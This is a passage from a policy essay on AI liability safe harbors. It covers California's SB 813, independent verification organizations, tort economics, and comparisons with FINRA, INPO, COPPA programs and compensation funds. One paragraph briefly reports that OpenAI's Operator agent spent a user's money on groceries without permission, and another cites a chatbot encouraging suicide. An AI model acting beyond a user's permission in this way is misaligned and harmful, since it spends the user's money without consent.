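The legislature tried to deny the benefit to developers that had acted recklessly, misled their IVO or ignored a correction the IVO required. For those developers, the whole rule on evidence would not apply. Read literally, that also lifted the ban on using verification against the state, so a developer that had lied to its IVO would have escaped a restriction that applied to honest developers. A court would surely try to avoid this result. The exclusion would also be hard to apply in practice, because the jury may have to decide whether the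 developer was reckless, and the judge would need to reach some view on that before letting the jury hear about the verification.

An earlier version of Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 took almost the opposite approach. In April 2026, the Office of Legislative Research described the bill's safe harbor program for businesses that used AI. A business that followed an approved program's guidelines would have counted as complying with the state's data privacy act and its ban on unfair trade practices. If someone alleged a violation, the business would have had at least ten days to fix it. During that time, the state could not have taken enforcement action if the program had certified that the business followed its guidelines.

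This protection was stronger than a presumption for claims under those two statutes, because no evidence could rebut it. It would have protected businesses against the state, and probably against consumers who sued over unfair practices. It didn't cover negligence or product defects, so the pedestrian's family could still have brought its main claims. The first enacted pilot gave developers some protection against claims by injured people but none against claims by the state.

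### What California's enacted clause adds

Under SB 813 as signed, an audit carried out according to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action." The clause applies to lawsuits over harm from developing, modifying or using AI. Both the developer and the fleet company could therefore rely on it, although an audit would be a weak defense against evidence that the company had seen the danger itself. The clause covers every kind of harm, while the 2025 versions covered only personal injury and property damage.

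This is close to what courts do already. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm. With working radios, the crews would have heard weather warnings, but the tugs had none, and few tug companies supplied them. Judge Learned Hand held the tug owner liable anyway, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Likewise, under California's standard jury instructions, jurors may consider what is customary, but following a custom doesn't excuse unreasonable conduct.

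The rule for regulations is similar. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American injury law, says that obeying a statute or regulation doesn't prevent a finding of negligence if a reasonable person would have done more. There are exceptions, such as *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), in which the California Supreme Court held that a maker of children's aspirin was not liable for printing its warnings only in English, because the law required only English. The words "not conclusive" in SB 813 should prevent a developer from making a similar argument about an audit. This protects injured people, although a court would have been unlikely to treat a private audit as conclusive even without the clause.

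In April 2025, the Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that courts could already take good standards into account. Sixteen months later, the legislature enacted a law that does little more than let courts do this.

The clause might spare a developer from having to argue that the jury should hear about its audit at all. It makes "the fact that an audit has been performed" relevant but doesn't mention what the auditor found. The ordinary rules of evidence, including the hearsay rule, would determine whether the jury sees the report. The clause also doesn't favor the developer. If the auditor had warned that the company had no procedure for investigating near misses, the family could use the audit to show that the developer knew of the problem and did nothing.

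An audit will probably help a developer less against a claim that its product was defective. In *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp.* (2018), the California Supreme Court allowed evidence of industry custom in a design-defect case if it bore on the design, not just on whether the manufacturer had been careful. An audit of a developer's internal controls is mostly about care, so a technical test of how often a driving application missed pedestrians would be more useful to the jury.

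The clause doesn't mention IVOs either. Any auditor who follows an identified standard can produce the evidence, so the clause would give a developer no extra benefit for hiring a state-designated one. The developer might still prefer an IVO because jurors would be more likely to trust it. The family's lawyer could respond by citing another provision of the text on GovBuddy, which says the law is not a state endorsement of any AI system.

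A company isn't automatically liable for having no audit or failing to follow a standard. The signed law does not establish liability "solely" for failure to comply, so the family could still use the failure as evidence of carelessness. The family could also argue, as in *The T. J. Hooper*, that a reasonable developer would have bought an audit even though neither the law nor industry custom required one.

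### Which standards count

The evidence clause covers only audits that follow "a standard identified under this chapter." Legislators added the clause in July 2026, when the bill still called for state safety standards for AI systems. Without those standards, the clause depends on a law that mainly governs how the Government Operations Agency chooses IVOs.

There are at least two ways to read what remains. Under the broader reading, any standard would count if the agency identified it under its duty to "identify and consider" existing standards when it writes its criteria for IVOs. The agency's sources may include AI developers as well as governments and professional bodies, so a developer might get its own safety framework identified and then present an audit against it as relevant evidence. A jury could give such an audit little weight, but the developer would have met the terms of the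 clause.

The narrower reading seems better. When accountants say they performed an audit "in accordance with" a standard, they usually mean a standard for auditors, which covers matters such as independence, evidence and record-keeping. The signed law fits this meaning because it is mostly about whether auditors are competent and independent. On this reading, the clause would let a jury hear that the auditor had worked properly, which would not establish that the driving application was safe or that anyone had measured it against a safety standard.

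The agency could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a list of the standards it has identified and explaining the purpose of each. The law requires it to publish "requirements or criteria" but doesn't clearly require it to publish standards. The agency could publish the list when it finishes the IVO requirements, which Governor Newsom has ordered to be done by May 1, 2027. A court wouldn't have to accept the agency's reading of the clause, but it would know which documents the agency had in mind.

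SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027, but no audit can qualify under the clause until the agency identifies a standard. Developers can still offer other audits as evidence under the ordinary rules, since California treats evidence as relevant if it has any reasonable tendency to prove or disprove a disputed fact that matters to the case. The clause may therefore make no difference to what a jury hears for the first months, and perhaps longer.

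### What the verifier would face

If the certificate was wrong, the family might want to sue the organization that issued it. As the committee described the March 2025 version, that organization's only penalty would be losing its designation. The committee suggested that the Attorney General, who had designated the organization, might be the only party left to sue. Even that lawsuit was doubtful, because California law generally protects the state from lawsuits over licensing decisions.

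The March 2025 defense didn't specify which defendants could use it. A private body that had carelessly certified the driving application might have been able to use its own certificate as a defense. Ohio's presumption doesn't specify which defendants can use it either. Most of its exceptions describe a company's dealings with an IVO, so they don't fit a case against the IVO itself. In such a case, the family might have to prove at least recklessness, by clear and convincing evidence.

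The May 2025 version protected only developers, and the signed California law does not protect IVOs. Ordinary injury law would apply, but the family would have a difficult case. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a California court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had endorsed the shoes with its seal. She said she had relied on the seal when she bought them. The pedestrian did not rely on the certificate for the vehicle's software and probably never knew it existed. The family would have to show that the verifier owed a duty to people on the street and that its carelessness helped put the vehicle there. The verifier would have a strong reply, because the fleet company decided to ignore what it had seen.

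## What injured people and safety incentives could lose

Injury law is meant to compensate people after accidents and to give companies a financial reason to prevent them. When a safe harbor blocks a claim, the injured person loses that compensation. Safety could improve or worsen, depending on whether the verification a developer accepts in return prevents more harm than the threat of lawsuits did.

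### The objections of 2025

In *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee objected to the March 26, 2025 version of SB 813, arguing that immunity makes injured people "absorb losses for which they are not responsible" and relieves companies of the need to take care. Its example is a certified companion chatbot that encourages a user's suicide. The user's family would get nothing, and the company would have less financial reason to look for the same fault in its conversations with other users.

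The committee also expected companies that deployed certified systems to avoid checking them for dangers. The immunity had an exception for intentional misconduct, so a company that examined a certified system and found a danger could end up in a worse legal position than one that never looked. Under ordinary negligence law, failing to check would be no defense. The committee thought developers would do little more than the certificate required, so that SB 813 would in practice have set a maximum level of safety, whereas SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set a minimum.

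The Consumer Attorneys of California wrote that immunity "erases the very purpose of civil justice." The civil-society coalition argued that competition would push certified developers to cut corners in design and training. It also listed discrimination and election disinformation among the harms that developers should have a reason to prevent. The bill had less effect on those two harms because its defense covered only claims for personal injury and property damage.

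All these objections assume that lawsuits currently make developers more careful. How much they do depends partly on how often injured people can win.

### An illustrative precaution

Suppose a developer can spend $2 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 5 percent to 2 percent. The precaution is worth taking because it reduces the expected harm by $3 million, from $5 million to $2 million. In the table, a liable developer is assumed to pay for the accident whether or not it was careful, as under strict liability. The table excludes legal fees and effects on reputation.

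| Rule | Developer's expected cost without the precaution | Developer's expected cost with it | Choice | Expected loss left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $5 million | $4 million | Takes it | None |
| Immunity without conditions | Nothing | $2 million | Skips it | $5 million |
| Victims have a 40% chance of recovery | $2 million | $2.8 million | Skips it | $3 million |
| Immunity for certified developers, who must take the precaution | No certificate, so no immunity | $2 million plus fees | Takes it if it joins | $2 million |

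In this example, certification produces as much safety as full liability, but victims bear the remaining $2 million of expected loss. The best argument for a safe harbor is that victims as a group do better under certification than under the 40 percent rule, even though they can't sue, because there are fewer accidents.

The safe harbor works only if the developer joins. When victims have a 40 percent chance of recovering damages, a developer that stays out and skips the precaution expects to pay $2 million, the same as the precaution costs, so any certification fee would keep it out. With a $200,000 fee, the developer joins only if the chance of recovery is above 44 percent. But above about 67 percent, it would take the precaution anyway because of the threat of lawsuits, and the safe harbor would only take compensation away from victims.

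Certification therefore improves safety in this example only when the chance of recovery is between 44 and 67 percent. Between 60 and 67 percent, victims lose more in compensation than they gain in safety. Other numbers would give a different range, but a safe harbor will always be worth most to developers where liability is strong, which is also where the public least needs a substitute for liability.

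Under negligence law, a careful developer owes nothing even if an accident happens. If courts never made mistakes and lawsuits cost nothing to defend, such a developer would gain nothing from a safe harbor against negligence claims. The safe harbor's value to a careful developer would therefore come from flaws in the court system, which is where supporters begin their case.

### The case for the trade

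Supporters argue that lawsuits are slow and uncertain, and that the courts deciding them lack technical knowledge. They also argue that certification requires more care than negligence law does, and that few developers will volunteer for it without a reward.

Lawsuits can take years. In August 2025, a jury found Tesla partly liable for a 2019 death involving its Autopilot system. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls this the first American verdict of its kind. Haykel adds that courts may struggle to divide responsibility among an AI agent's developer, the company that deploys it and the person who uses it. He describes how a reporter logged OpenAI's Operator agent into his grocery account and the agent spent $31.43 on eggs without his permission. A court might find the reporter partly at fault. In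 Virginia and four other jurisdictions, an injured person who is even 1 percent at fault can recover nothing. A safe harbor might therefore be worth less to developers there than elsewhere.

Dean Ball makes a subtler argument in Hyperdimensional's *Putting Private Governance into Action*, which sets out an earlier version of his plan that would have shielded certified developers from all tort claims. He says a developer that discovers an unlikely but catastrophic danger might keep quiet so that it can later tell a court that no one could reasonably have foreseen the harm. This is plausible for dangers that no one else would have found, but keeping quiet is risky because the injured person's lawyers can demand the developer's internal records. The committee had found that SB 813's immunity would also encourage companies to avoid knowing about dangers. Ohio's bill handles this better, because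 a developer can lose its protection by failing to tell its IVO about new risks.

If lawsuits work badly, a legislature could also improve them. Haykel suggests that courts presume a developer is liable when a plaintiff shows that the developer's departure from published best practices caused an injury. The developer would then have to show that it had complied or, if no standard applied, that it had maintained reasonable safeguards. This nearly reverses SB 813's May 2025 presumption, which favored the developer. A supporter of immunity could reply that Haykel's proposal wouldn't make damages more predictable, and Ball notes that courts award strikingly different amounts for similar injuries. That is a fair complaint, but a limit on damages would address it more directly than immunity.

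The claim that certification demands more care is harder to assess, because the March 2025 bill required "heightened care" without defining it. An IVO could well demand more than a jury would on the subjects it examines, but a jury can consider any precaution, including ones the IVO never considered. Suppose a second precaution would cost $500,000 and cut the risk in the example from 2 percent to 1 percent. A developer facing full liability would take it, because it would save $1 million in expected damages. A certified developer with immunity would have no financial reason to take it if the IVO's standard omitted it.

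Supporters can answer that IVOs would update their standards, learn from several developers at once, and find faults before anyone got hurt. These are real advantages over lawsuits, but none of them requires immunity for dangers that the IVO didn't check. Haykel also doubts that the science is ready. OpenAI's safeguards to stop Operator from spending money without permission failed after the company released it. In comments to NTIA, The Future Society, an AI policy organization, warned of "liability-washing," in which companies buy audits to escape liability.

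The third claim, that developers need a reward, bears most directly on the bills. Ball calls his plan "all upside" for developers, since they can leave whenever they like. The Senate committee suggested that the trust a certificate earned from customers and government buyers could be enough of a reward. Developers need no reward where audits are compulsory, as they now are for the largest developers in Illinois.

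California will now provide some evidence, since SB 813 was signed without a safe harbor. If many developers hire IVOs anyway, the claim is wrong. If few do, the claim is probably right, but the state would still have to choose between offering legal protection and requiring audits.

### When liability works and when regulation works

The economist Steven Shavell's 1984 article "Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety" compares the two approaches on four considerations. Liability works better when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, because it lets them choose their own precautions. It also tends to cost less to administer, since courts act only after harm occurs. Regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm they might cause, or when they would probably escape a lawsuit.

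Developers usually know more about their AI systems than a state agency does, which favors liability over regulation. But a victim of fraud may never learn which model the criminal used, and a catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns. Both problems favor regulation. Shavell concluded that society should often use both liability and regulation. He warned that if complying with regulations protected companies from liability, none would do more than the regulations required, even though some pose unusual risks or could easily do more. The Senate committee made much the same objection to SB 813 four decades later.

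The earlier example shows the problem of limited assets. If the developer has only $20 million, it can't pay more than that for a $100 million accident. Its expected payment is $1 million without the precaution and $400,000 with it. Spending $2 million on the precaution would save it only $600,000, so it skips the precaution even under full liability. It would need about $67 million in assets for the threat of a lawsuit to make the precaution worth buying.

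A voluntary safe harbor doesn't solve this problem. The same developer wouldn't join, because it would have to spend $2 million, plus fees, to escape an expected liability of $1 million. Shavell's reasoning supports compulsory regulation for companies that can't pay damages, but the state safe harbor bills offer these companies a reward they have little reason to want.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would strengthen liability instead. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024), he argued that the creators of frontier models should be strictly liable for the harm their models cause. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, he presented liability as perhaps the best tool for shaping developers' decisions. A Lawfare article makes the more modest case that tort law is worth exploring because no one knows whether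 or when the United States will adequately regulate frontier AI.

In another 2024 paper, "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence," Weil suggested a way to deal with harm too large for a developer to pay for. Courts would add punitive damages in smaller cases that could have turned into catastrophes. If, for example, a type of failure caused $10 million in damage 99 times for every time it caused $10 billion, courts could spread the $10 billion over the smaller cases by adding about $100 million to each. The developer would then face the cost of the catastrophe before it happened.

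Weil's proposal has a serious weakness, because courts would have to estimate the odds of events that have never occurred. Strict liability also addresses only part of Ball's case, since a developer would have to pay for many misuses that it had taken every sensible step to prevent. But the proposal also shows that small lawsuits can provide a warning about larger dangers, and a safe harbor that blocked them would remove that warning as well as the victims' compensation.

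### Systems that limit lawsuits but still pay victims

Congress has restricted lawsuits against other industries while giving injured people another way to seek compensation. It created the main federal program for vaccine injuries in 1986, after lawsuits drove some manufacturers out of the market and led others to raise prices, according to KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026).

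A person injured by a vaccine must usually petition the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program before suing the manufacturer, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. If the injury appears on an official list and began within the stated time, the program generally presumes that the vaccine caused it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains that petitioners can reject the outcome and sue, although the law limits such suits. A tax of 75 cents per dose pays for the awards. Petitioners can't get punitive damages. If the injured person died, the estate receives $250,000, and the U.S. Code caps awards for pain and suffering at the same amount.

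The federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) runs the program with the courts and the Justice Department. By August 1, 2026, the program had found 13,310 petitions eligible for compensation and dismissed 13,360, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). A case takes two to three years on average. Over the program's life, about 89 percent of its payments have gone to petitioners and the rest to lawyers and legal costs, which is close to the 85 percent Ball cites when he compares the program with tort law. But in the 2025 fiscal year, the petitioners' share was only 69 percent. One likely reason is that the program now covers more minor injuries, for which awards are smaller but petitioners still need a lawyer. These figures exclude the government's own costs.

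A second federal program covers vaccines and treatments for public health emergencies, including COVID-19. Manufacturers have broad immunity, and applicants for compensation get no hearing before a judge and no help with legal fees. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) shows that by June 1, 2026 the program had found only 149 of 8,004 decided claims eligible. Nearly three-quarters of the denials were for missing medical records or a missed filing deadline. Many of the claims may have been weak, but a fund with strict procedures can leave most applicants with no compensation and little chance to sue.

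Nuclear power companies have a cap on their liability rather than immunity. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 now provides more than $16 billion for an accident, according to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Each plant's owner carries $500 million in private insurance per site. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5 percent surcharge. If that money runs out, Congress decides whether to provide more.

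After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who evacuated and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, though the last lawsuit didn't end until 2003. A similar pool for AI would have far fewer members than the nuclear industry's. If six frontier developers had to supply $15 billion, each would owe $2.5 billion, which the largest could perhaps afford but a small developer could not.

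Vaccine makers and nuclear plant operators also have to satisfy federal safety regulators before they can sell a vaccine or run a reactor. That requirement matters because a fund doesn't necessarily encourage safety. Vaccine makers pay the same tax however careful they are. If the developer in the example paid a fixed contribution to a fund and faced no lawsuits, it would save no money by taking the precaution.

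Haykel points to the federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund as an alternative. It can pay victims when the responsible company won't, then recover the money from that company. An AI fund could do the same, so victims wouldn't have to wait for a court to decide who was to blame. Its administrators would still have to decide which harms to cover and how much to charge, with little data on past claims. Haykel also suggests granting developers immunity only if they pass an audit and join a compensation fund. The safe harbor bills in California, Ohio and Minnesota didn't require developers to contribute to a fund. If all participating developers contributed the same amount, the safest might stay out to avoid paying for the others.

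### Insurance and narrower forms of protection

Liability insurance could protect victims and preserve the incentive for safety if the premium depends on the risk. An insurer that could verify the precaution might charge the developer about $5 million without it and $2 million with it, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit. The developer would then spend $2 million on the precaution to save $3 million in premiums. This would work even for the developer with $20 million in assets if the state required it to carry $100 million in coverage. IVOs could help because an insurer would want an independent report on the developer's safeguards before setting a price.

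In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) warn that insurance probably won't work without liability. A company that no one can sue has little reason to buy liability coverage, and its insurer has little reason to check its safety. A full safe harbor would therefore weaken the safety incentives that come from insurance as well as those that come from lawsuits.

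If an insurer can't tell careful developers from careless ones, it has to charge them similar premiums, which removes the incentive to be careful. Private insurers may also be unwilling to cover the largest losses. Even after decades of nuclear power, the required private coverage is only $500 million per site, and the rest of the money comes from the industry's shared pool. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) are skeptical of relying on either liability or insurance.

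Legislators could still reward verification with something less than immunity. Haykel suggests capping the damages that a certified developer owes. In the $100 million example, the cap would have to exceed about $67 million for lawsuits alone to make the precaution worthwhile. A lower cap might be acceptable if the IVO required the precaution, but it would still weaken the incentive to go beyond the IVO's standard. Replying to a reader on Hyperdimensional, Ball raised the possibility of making developers liable after the fact for harm so serious that they lose their certificates, though he saw problems with this too.

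Another option, which Haykel credits to Weil, would protect developers only from lawsuits by customers and users who had agreed to use a certified product. Bystanders could still sue, so the family of the pedestrian in the committee's driving example would keep its claim. But many people harmed by chatbots are users who accepted the company's terms, so the rule could block claims like those families are now bringing against OpenAI.

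## Self-regulatory organizations under government supervision as models

Private bodies already police several American industries under a government agency's supervision. The best known are self-regulatory organizations (SROs), industry-based bodies that make or enforce rules for their members. An IVO has clients instead of members and is supposed to be independent of the companies it checks. But in both models, the government hands work to a private body and keeps some control over it.

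In a full system of supervised self-regulation, a law gives the private body its role and obliges companies to join. The body writes rules, inspects its members and punishes violators. A government agency can review or overrule the body's actions. Many private bodies that supporters of verification cite do only one of these jobs. A standard-setter writes rules but doesn't check who follows them. A testing laboratory such as UL, which certifies electrical goods, examines a product but has no authority over its maker. A financial auditor gives an opinion on a company's accounts but can't fine the company or bar it from business.

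The table compares three systems that do more than one of these jobs.

| | FINRA (securities) | INPO (nuclear power) | Children's privacy programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis in law | Federal securities law | None | Federal privacy law |
| Membership | Compulsory | Voluntary, but universal | Voluntary |
| Rules | Needs federal approval for most | Sets its own | Needs federal approval |
| Inspection | Regular, and after complaints | About every two years | At least once a year |
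| Discipline | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Confidential grades and pressure from peers | Program's own penalties, including removal |
| Government's power | Can overturn rules and penalties | Regulates the plants itself | Can revoke approval or sue a member |

### FINRA and the securities industry

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. *Securities Regulation* (2024), a report to Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counts more than 3,300 of them. Any broker-dealer that deals with the public has to join FINRA, so expulsion can end its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews FINRA's proposed rules, hears appeals against its penalties and inspects its programs. The SEC began 21 program inspections in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. GAO's public report identifies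 what the SEC inspected but omits the findings because the SEC considered them sensitive.

FINRA often punishes its members. Its *Key Statistics* lists 730 new disciplinary actions in 2024, along with 182 people barred from the industry, four firms expelled and $24 million in restitution ordered. According to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025 but budgets as if it will collect none. This reduces the temptation to fine firms to raise revenue.

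It's harder to tell whether FINRA makes brokers more honest. From 2004 to 2008, FINRA and its predecessors expelled an average of 21 firms and barred 433 people a year. From 2020 to 2024, the averages were about 4 firms and 220 people, although the number of registered representatives had barely fallen. Brokers may be behaving better, or FINRA may have become more lenient. A count of the faults an IVO found would be just as ambiguous.

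*Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program* (Bowsher, Brown and colleagues, 2009) examines how FINRA missed two large frauds that exposed weaknesses in its inspections. The report is blunt, even though all four committee members were public governors of FINRA.

Between 2003 and 2005, FINRA's predecessor received credible warnings from at least five sources about certificates of deposit sold by Allen Stanford's firm. One was a five-page letter from the SEC's Fort Worth office explaining why the supposed investments couldn't have produced such high and steady returns. Staff in Dallas cut their investigation short because they doubted that certificates from an offshore bank counted as securities. Their examination led to a $10,000 fine for advertising violations, and they didn't send the SEC's letter to senior managers in Washington until December 2008. Customers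 held about $1.5 billion of the certificates in October 2004 and about $7.2 billion when the SEC shut the program down in February 2009.

Bernard Madoff's fraud cost investors an estimated $64 billion. He ran it from a separate floor with separate bank accounts, and his firm told FINRA that it had no customer accounts. Bowsher and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had warned FINRA. But FINRA's routine examinations relied almost entirely on information from the firms being examined, and they urged it to check that information against banks and other outside sources. An IVO that sees only the records a developer chooses to provide would have the same weakness. Direct government regulation also failed in this case, as the SEC received detailed complaints about Madoff for years and still missed the fraud.

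The industry's influence over FINRA has been another problem. In 1996, the SEC found that Nasdaq's market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell shares, had undue influence over FINRA's predecessor, which then owned the Nasdaq market. The SEC required the predecessor to give people from outside the industry a substantial role in its governance. Industry now has 10 seats on FINRA's board of 22 to 25, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), and the public has a majority. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that FINRA asked the SEC in November 2026 to approve a board on which industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two.

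FINRA argues that the old conflict of interest ended when its predecessor gave up Nasdaq in 2006, and that independent hearings and SEC oversight still protect its judgment. The SEC can refuse the request. A state that wanted IVOs to stay independent could put the main requirements in the statute, so that only the legislature could remove them.

### The nuclear operators' institute

The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident, to raise standards at every plant. No law required companies to join, but every company that operated a commercial reactor in the United States did.

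INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years, including experienced staff from other companies. It grades the plant from 1 to 5 and shares the grades with the industry's chief executives, so they know which of their colleagues have fallen behind. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premiums. INPO can't fine a company or close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can do both, and it keeps its own inspectors at each site.

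Joseph Rees's 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes how INPO and the NRC dealt with the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO warned the plant's owner about poor management for years, with little effect. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company a scathing letter, and its two top executives left within months. INPO's warnings had much more force after the NRC closed the plant.

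American reactors produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90 percent in 2002, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. INPO probably contributed to these improvements, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and companies had commercial reasons to keep their plants running.

INPO has also missed serious dangers. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage.

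INPO keeps its grades and reports confidential, which encourages plant staff to admit mistakes but also prevents people who live near a plant from finding out how INPO rates it. A state would struggle to copy this confidentiality for AI, because one purpose of verification is to give customers and the public evidence they can trust.

### The children's privacy programs

The programs that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) approves for children's online privacy are the closest legal parallel to the state bills, because companies that join voluntarily get regulatory protection. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) restricts the information websites and apps may collect from children under 13. An organization can write guidelines that protect children at least as well as the government's rule and ask the FTC to approve them. The agency invites public comment and has 180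 days to decide. Mintz's *FTC Approves Another COPPA Safe Harbor Program* (2014) explains that each program must review its members' practices every year, discipline those that break the guidelines and provide a way to resolve complaints.

A company that follows an approved program's guidelines counts as complying with the COPPA rule, violations of which can cost more than $50,000 each. The FTC can still act against a certified company that breaks the guidelines. Some programs slightly overstate the protection in their advertising. For example, PRIVO's *What Is a COPPA Safe Harbor and Why Work With One* says that a service, once certified, "is considered compliant with COPPA." Unlike COPPA, the March 2025 version of SB 813 required only a valid certificate for a developer to be protected.

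COPPA's safe harbor also limits injured people's ability to sue much less than the Ohio and Minnesota bills would. Parents have no right to sue under COPPA itself, and compliance with it is not a general defense to a claim for negligence or a defective product. The safe harbor mostly protects companies from government enforcement, while the bills would protect them from people who can sue today. COPPA is therefore a precedent for letting private programs check compliance with a public rule, but not for letting their approval block injury claims.

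The programs have a weak record of checking their members. In 2014, the FTC accused TRUSTe, which ran one of the programs, of skipping more than 1,000 annual reviews for its privacy seals. Irwin Reyes and colleagues tested 5,855 children's Android apps for a 2018 paper and found no clear sign that certification improved privacy. On some measures, certified apps seemed to do worse.

In 2021, the FTC removed a COPPA safe harbor program for the first time, after warning that its operator, Aristotle, might not be monitoring members adequately. Winston & Strawn's *FTC Approves Sixth COPPA Safe Harbor Program* dates the first approvals to 2001, so the first removal took twenty years. That may be too slow to make other operators fear losing their approval.

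Supervision has since become stricter. The FTC's *COPPA Final Rule* (2025) requires each program to publish a list of the companies and services it covers and update it every six months. Such a list would have helped expose Miniclip, a game company that kept claiming to belong to a program for about four years after being removed from it. Programs must also explain every three years how their technology checks members' compliance. BBB National Programs' *Foghorn Whistle Blows* adds that the programs' annual assessments must now explicitly cover security as well as privacy. SB 813 as signed doesn't require IVOs to publish a list of the companies they assess.

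### Fathom's own comparisons

Fathom cites different models in its argument for the January 2026 version of SB 813, which the Senate floor analysis on GovBuddy quotes. They are FASB in financial reporting, NIST frameworks in cybersecurity and LEED in environmental compliance. Fathom says they prove that "sector-led, state-enabled governance fosters both innovation and accountability."

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) is a private body that writes accounting standards. It doesn't inspect or punish companies. Public companies follow its standards because the SEC requires them to, outside auditors check their accounts, and a separate board inspects the auditors. FASB is a good precedent for letting private experts write technical rules under a strong regulator, but it isn't evidence that a voluntary verifier can make companies accountable.

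The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a federal agency, so its frameworks aren't examples of private regulation. Its cybersecurity framework is voluntary for most companies, and NIST doesn't certify that anyone follows it. But since 2018, an Ohio safe harbor law has given businesses an affirmative defense to some lawsuits over data breaches if they can prove in court that their security programs reasonably conformed to the NIST framework or another recognized standard. Ohio's law is a better precedent for Fathom's proposal than the framework alone, although it doesn't use IVOs.

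The U.S. Green Building Council, a nonprofit, created LEED, a voluntary rating system for buildings, and an affiliated organization awards the certificates. Fathom's comparison works best here because builders choose to pay for certification and many customers value it. But a popular certificate doesn't necessarily produce the result it is supposed to certify. John Scofield found in 2013 that LEED-certified office buildings in New York City, as a group, used about as much energy as other offices.

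### Whether AI meets the conditions for success

Three cases are too few to prove what makes supervised self-regulation work, but the differences between them suggest possible explanations. Nuclear companies helped INPO because they feared that another accident anywhere could close all their plants. The industry's shared insurance pool also gives them a financial reason to help.

AI developers share some of this exposure, because a catastrophe involving one model could lead to severe restrictions on all of them. But a developer may gain when a rival's failure causes a smaller harm. For example, parents who hear that one chatbot encouraged a suicide might switch to another. Nuclear companies in the 1980s mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers. AI developers compete directly, so they have more reason to keep their methods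 secret. Dean Ball's plan would create a shared risk by removing the safe harbor from every client of a private body that lost its license.

Performance is also easier to measure in nuclear power than in AI. INPO can track emergency shutdowns and workers' radiation doses, and engineers know a good deal about how small faults combine into large accidents. Some harms from AI, such as car crashes, are as easy to count, but catastrophic risk is harder to measure.

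Nuclear plants had a strong reason to follow INPO's advice because the NRC could close them, and the SEC can sue a broker regardless of what FINRA decides. California's Government Operations Agency will have no such power over developers unless the legislature enacts the shutdown powers that the state recommended in November 2026. Until then, much of the threat to a careless developer comes from lawsuits, and a safe harbor would weaken that threat.

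FINRA's members can't leave it and stay in business, and a nuclear company that left INPO would have trouble getting insurance. Companies in the children's privacy programs can leave or choose another program, as developers could under the schemes in Ohio, Minnesota and Connecticut. That freedom adds to the problem of auditors who depend on their clients for income. On most of these conditions, the state schemes are closer to the children's privacy programs than to FINRA or INPO, although the privacy programs have the weakest record of the three.

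### How much public power a private body can hold

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress can let a private body assist a federal agency but can't let it exercise government power unsupervised. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let part of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a telephone subsidy program in which a private company helps calculate the charges that fund it, because the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decisions.

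The main current case on FINRA began when it tried to expel Alpine Securities, a broker-dealer. FINRA had determined that Alpine violated an earlier order more than 35,000 times by charging over $4 million in unreasonable fees and commissions. In November 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington temporarily barred FINRA from expelling the firm before the SEC reviewed the decision. The court reasoned, as quoted in the National Law Review, that Alpine would probably win its claim that FINRA can't put a firm out of business without government control. Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024) describes a partial dissent by Judge Justin Walker, who would have stopped the whole proceeding because FINRA "wields significant executive authority."

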